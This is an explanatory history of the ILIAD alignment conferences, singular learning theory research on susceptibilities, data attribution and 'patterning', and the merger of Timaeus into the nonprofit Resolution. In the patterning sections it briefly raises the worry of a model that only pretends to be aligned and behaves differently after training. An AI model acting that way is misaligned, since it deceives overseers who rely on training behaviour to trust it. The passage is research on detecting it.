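ILIAD met from August 28 to September 3, 2024, at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The organizers had advertised a five-day conference for more than 100 people, and about 120 came. Tickets were free, with financial support for those who needed it, and the organizers received many more applications than they had places. Besides the unconference sessions, *Announcing ILIAD* promised five organized tracks:

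| Track | Lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Jesse Hoogland | Bayesian learning and the loss landscape of neural networks |
| Computational mechanics | Paul Riechers | How complex systems process information |
| Agent foundations | Daniel Hermann | How agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire |
| Causal incentives | Tom Everitt | Causal models of agents and their incentives |
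| How It All Fits Together | John Wentworth | Where the field comes from and where it is going |

Formally, SLT had one track and one lead, like the other subjects. Of the eleven speakers confirmed by June, Murfet and Hoogland came from the SLT programme. Computational mechanics had at least two speakers, Riechers and James Crutchfield, who pioneered the field. Everitt represented causal incentives, and Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy all worked on the theory of agents. This list is only a rough guide to the conference, because participants at an unconference decide much of the programme after they arrive.

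Some of the speakers from outside the SLT group knew its ideas before ILIAD. Wentworth and Kosoy had both commented publicly on the 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability. In a May 2024 paper, Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, and several colleagues argued that degeneracy makes a network's internal structure harder to see, and they looked for a way to describe networks that removes the degeneracy. One of his co-authors, Jake Mendel, had also worked with Murfet's group on the toy model of superposition.

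Watanabe was not one of the eleven announced speakers, and neither the organizers' account of the conference nor Hoogland's mentions him as a participant. In March 2024, however, he gave a talk in Tokyo called "Singular Learning Theory, Deep Learning, and AI Alignment". RIKEN AIP (2024), a Japanese research centre for AI, published a video of it.

The topics of the SLT talks are harder to establish. *Announcing ILIAD2* links to an online schedule, but the two announcements, Timaeus's list of events and the interview with Filan give no titles for the SLT sessions. Hoogland may well have presented the work on stages in small transformers or the study of individual attention heads, which came out a month later, but this is a guess based on the dates. Timaeus published a set of SLT exercises by Zach Furman on August 30, the third day of the conference, but it is unclear whether they were meant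 for the participants.

In an interview with Filan that autumn, Hoogland said that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory of SLT, while Timaeus tried to get the tools working on the largest models as quickly as possible. Part of Hoogland's job was to study other researchers' agendas, look for questions that SLT could help with, and talk to those researchers. ILIAD was well suited to this because it brought several theoretical fields together, although Hoogland did not name any collaboration that began there. That November, Timaeus helped organize the first Australian AI Safety Forum with the Gradient Institute and groups connected to the University of Sydney.

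### The first Proceedings

The organizers also used ILIAD to try out a journal. They argued that conceptual, highly mathematical and long-term alignment research had no good venue in academic publishing, and that much of it appeared only on forums or in private discussions (ILIAD, 2025). Some academics thought this work was sloppy and ignored earlier literature, while some alignment researchers thought academia was slow and avoided the hard problems. The organizers saw truth in both complaints and wanted a publication that combined careful review with the speed of a forum.

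The first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* came out in April 2025 with nine workshop papers. The organizers called the delay of more than eight months "silly", especially for people who expected AI to advance quickly. They had no experience of running a review process, and the work was not their main priority. They had also randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed papers outside their expertise. Still, they had received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and were satisfied with the quality.

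For the second issue, they aimed to finish reviews within two months and planned to pay about $200 for each useful one. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each accepted paper to help readers decide whether to read it. They were already considering a permanent journal, an idea that later led to the Alignment Journal.

The organizers' report does not name the nine papers, so it does not show whether any were about SLT. Even a full list would be a poor measure of SLT's importance at the conference. In April 2025, replying to a reader who asked which topics were suitable, the organizers wrote that they generally wanted to avoid papers that existing journals could review well, and gave "almost all interpretability" as an example. They may have been less strict about the first issue, but SLT researchers did have other places to publish. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics,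 accepted the paper on the LLC, and ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the study of individual attention heads as a spotlight paper.

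## The 2025 and 2026 conferences and the merger into Resolution

The second ILIAD conference, ODYSSEY, met at Lighthaven from August 25 to 29, 2025. It was again an unconference with free tickets, for more than 100 people. *Announcing ILIAD2* promised a featured talk to anyone whose paper passed a first review for the conference's Proceedings. It also listed scalable oversight and safety by debate as topics, neither of which had been a track at ILIAD 2024. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Safety by debate is one such approach, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

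Murfet and Hoogland both planned to attend. A copy of the ODYSSEY website, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, lists 14 confirmed attendees. Murfet and Hoogland are the only two from the SLT programme, and the others include Wentworth, Riechers, Bushnaq, and Jacob Hilton of the research group ARC. (The wiki's own summary wrongly describes ILIAD as a conference on AI and defence.) Neither the announcement nor the website gives the title of any SLT session.

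The effect on agent foundations is easier to trace. One researcher in that field wrote in autumn 2025 that AI safety collaborators had tended to drift apart for a decade, but that this had changed in the spring. The change began at a different conference, at Carnegie Mellon University, where a conversation with Scott Garrabrant led the researcher to write a paper for ODYSSEY. Writing it made some of Garrabrant's older mathematics seem urgent rather than just interesting. Sam Eisenstat's ODYSSEY paper built on the mathematics of Wentworth's work on abstraction, and the two papers turned out to use similar tools. So ILIAD at least gave people a reason to write their ideas down where colleagues could use them, though the researcher doesn't mention SLT.

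### From watching training to choosing data

Three weeks after ODYSSEY, Hoogland (2025) described the direction of the SLT programme in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Hoogland repeated the argument of *You Are What You Eat* that alignment comes down to choosing the right training data. For example, training on next-token prediction with internet text produces a language model, and applying the same method to well-behaved answers is safety training.

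One obstacle is that networks can reach the same loss in different ways. Another is that networks that behave identically in training can behave differently afterwards, and the standard worry is a model that only pretends to be aligned. The earlier studies of stages could show when something changed inside a network, but researchers also need to know which data change which part in order to choose data.

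In April, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a way to measure this. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a weak magnetic field. A network's susceptibility is how one component, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the data.

To define it, replace a small share h of the training data with new data. Let φ(w) be the rise in training loss when the head's weights move to w and the rest of the network stays fixed. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ over the posterior near the trained network. This average is closely related to the head's own LLC. The susceptibility is

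χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0.

It therefore measures roughly how fast the head's LLC changes as the new data come in.

Finding this derivative doesn't require retraining. Let ΔL(w) be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the usual data. Mixing in the new data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting w by exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)), so settings that do badly on the new data lose weight. If φ is high at those same settings, its average falls. For small h, this gives

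χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The settings come from SGLD, the sampler researchers also use to estimate the LLC.

Suppose the new data consist of one token in its context, and the sampler draws only three settings, with φ at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and ΔL at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average product is about 0.0073 and the product of the averages is 0.006, so χ is about −0.0013. Here, changes to the head that hurt the network overall also make the token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict. Baker and colleagues interpret the signs this way only after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

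They computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the small two-layer language model from the studies of stages, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, and then looked for the patterns that explained most of the variation. The main pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was much the same for every head and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. This small pattern is probably real, because it separated them in all four training runs and earlier researchers had identified the same circuit by disabling heads. A third pattern matched the known bracket-matching heads less clearly.

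In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as grammatical patterns and pieces of code. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, a more common tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. The two methods work very differently, so the overlap is some evidence that both find real structure in the models.

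### Tracing a prediction to its training data

The same formula can measure how one training example affects a network's prediction on another. Statisticians have long used influence functions for this. The classical version requires the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction. A degenerate network has directions in which the loss doesn't curve, so its Hessian has no inverse and researchers rely on approximations.

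Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian. They define the influence of example i on example j as

−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples as the sampler moves around the trained network. If the losses rise and fall together, giving example i more weight in training should lower the loss on example j. In Pythia-2.8B, with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

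A stricter test is to retrain a network many times on random subsets of its training data and check whether the method predicted the new losses. Kreer and colleagues did this with a network of about two million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The method predicted about as well as EK-FAC, a leading classical approximation, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. On Pythia-14M, EK-FAC predicted better, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

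The Bayesian method is faster on larger models because EK-FAC needs a lot of computation before it can process the first query. On the largest Pythia models that Kreer and colleagues tried, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much computation, so they compared only the resources the two methods used, not how well they predict.

### Patterning

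Hoogland's talk also mentioned a more ambitious goal called patterning, which means designing training data to give a model the internal structure you want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, worked this out in January 2026. Put the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each head and a column for each token. A small change dh in how heavily the tokens count in training then changes the heads' averages by

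dμ = χ · dh.

To get a desired change dμ, solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect. Reweighting the available data cannot produce every effect.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit. They used the second pattern from Baker and colleagues' study to pick out the tokens most tied to the circuit, then gave those tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, training four networks at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With 2 or 4 they formed earlier than usual, and networks at 4 often had three induction heads instead of the normal one or two. The effect is clear, but most people who know that induction heads copy from repeated text could have guessed it without computing susceptibilities.

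Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested strings of parentheses. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers were equal. These two rules give different answers only on the omitted strings, which makes the experiment a toy version of two models that behave the same in training and differently afterwards.

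Since both rules have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Strings that are almost nested, but have an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, make the nesting rule more complex. When Wang and Murfet added more of these, all 100 networks they trained learned to count. Average accuracy on the missing strings, where only the nesting rule gives the right answer, fell from 31% to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal counts raised it to 50%.

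The second of these changes worked, but not for the expected reason. The almost-equal strings should have raised λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that is exact only for very small changes. They also assume that gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours, an assumption they call "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

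There is a further problem with using this against deception. To find the right strings, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule, but someone worried that a large model is deceptive won't usually have an honest copy to compare it with.

### A test at a billion parameters

By 2026, researchers had applied SLT measurements to models with up to nine billion parameters, but had no independently identified mechanism to check the measurements against at that scale. Ji, Wang and Sun supplied one in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, so their paper is also a test by people outside Timaeus.

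Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, at all 154 of its saved checkpoints. The task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings, and the finished model does this correctly about 60% of the time. Without using SLT, they identified 26 components that take part in the task by disabling components and changing the signals between them. Then they measured how the loss rises around each of the model's 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately.

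In the finished model, removing components with a higher LLC tended to change the predictions more. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. To follow the model through training, Ji and colleagues used the Fisher trace, which measures how sharply the loss curves around a component. Changes in the Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component.

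Much of that correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues instead compared each component's curvature with the effect of removing a typical component, the correlation was still 0.50. A different measure, which counts the directions that the data constrain, was more specific to each component. But for the components of the bracket circuit, its correlation with the effect of removal during training was only 0.09.

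The study also raises doubts about the usual way of estimating the LLC. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. When Ji and colleagues kept their samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one typical setting, the non-quadratic part of the loss added about 0.03% to the estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they penalized high loss more strongly, without settling on a single value. In this model, then, the extra flatness of examples like x²y⁴ made almost no difference, and the LLC mostly measured the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably.

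This result comes from one model and one artificial task. The correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

### Timaeus becomes part of Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus merged with researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to form a nonprofit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Its research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and helped develop debate as a safety method. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts also came from AISI. The founders from Timaeus were Hoogland, van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Murfet, who had given up a tenured position in mathematics. Timaeus had eight staff in early 2025, and Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

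The founders think that superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, and that the mostly experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to provide good reasons to trust a superintelligence before it arrives. They also think no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how companies train their largest models. They want AI systems to do much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power and engineering. A large organization can also afford the security that companies may demand before sharing their best models. The founders chose not to join a company partly because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles.

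The founders also expect different fields to make faster progress together, and SLT is their main example. It might identify when and how to intervene in training (the "knobs"), but it can't determine what a model's behaviour should be, which scalable oversight could help with. In return, learning theory could help with debate, because a debate game with a safe equilibrium is useless if training never reaches it. SLT is only one of Resolution's bets. It falls under learning theory, alongside computational mechanics, and the other areas include scalable oversight, game theory and heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain what a model knows from its mechanisms. The founders accept that every one of these bets could fail.

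Resolution first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. It then received a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which had also supported the work on susceptibilities. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other researchers. According to Resolution, the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. By comparison, Timaeus had about $2.5 million for all of 2025.

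There is no direct evidence that ILIAD brought the two groups together. In its launch announcement, Resolution credits the experience of working together and doesn't mention ILIAD, which also doesn't appear in the acknowledgements of the papers on susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions. ODYSSEY's topics included SLT, debate and scalable oversight, but Timaeus and AISI were already partners by February 2025, six months before the conference, and none of the three founders from AISI is among the confirmed attendees on its website. ILIAD 2024 was early enough to have played a part.

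### AENEID and the Alignment Journal

The third conference, AENEID, took place at Lighthaven from August 3 to 7, 2026, two months after the merger. The organizers planned for up to twice ODYSSEY's attendance of about 100, and kept the free tickets, unconference format and topics. Resolution's plans for Berkeley would have made it easy for SLT researchers to come, but ILIAD's announcement lists no attendees or sessions, so their part in AENEID is undocumented.

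By then, Iliad had grown from a conference into an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment. It scheduled a three-week introductory course at Lighthaven immediately after AENEID, and planned a three-month research fellowship and more courses for the autumn.

The idea of a permanent journal had also moved forward. *An Alignment Journal* announced plans for fast peer review of foundational alignment research. Reviewers would be paid and credited, and would write an abstract for readers. The founders think that workshops filter papers poorly, and that on online forums only the most popular work gets careful expert review. In a comment on *An Alignment Journal*, a member of the team called the ILIAD conferences a precursor to the journal, where they had experimented with other ways of paying reviewers.
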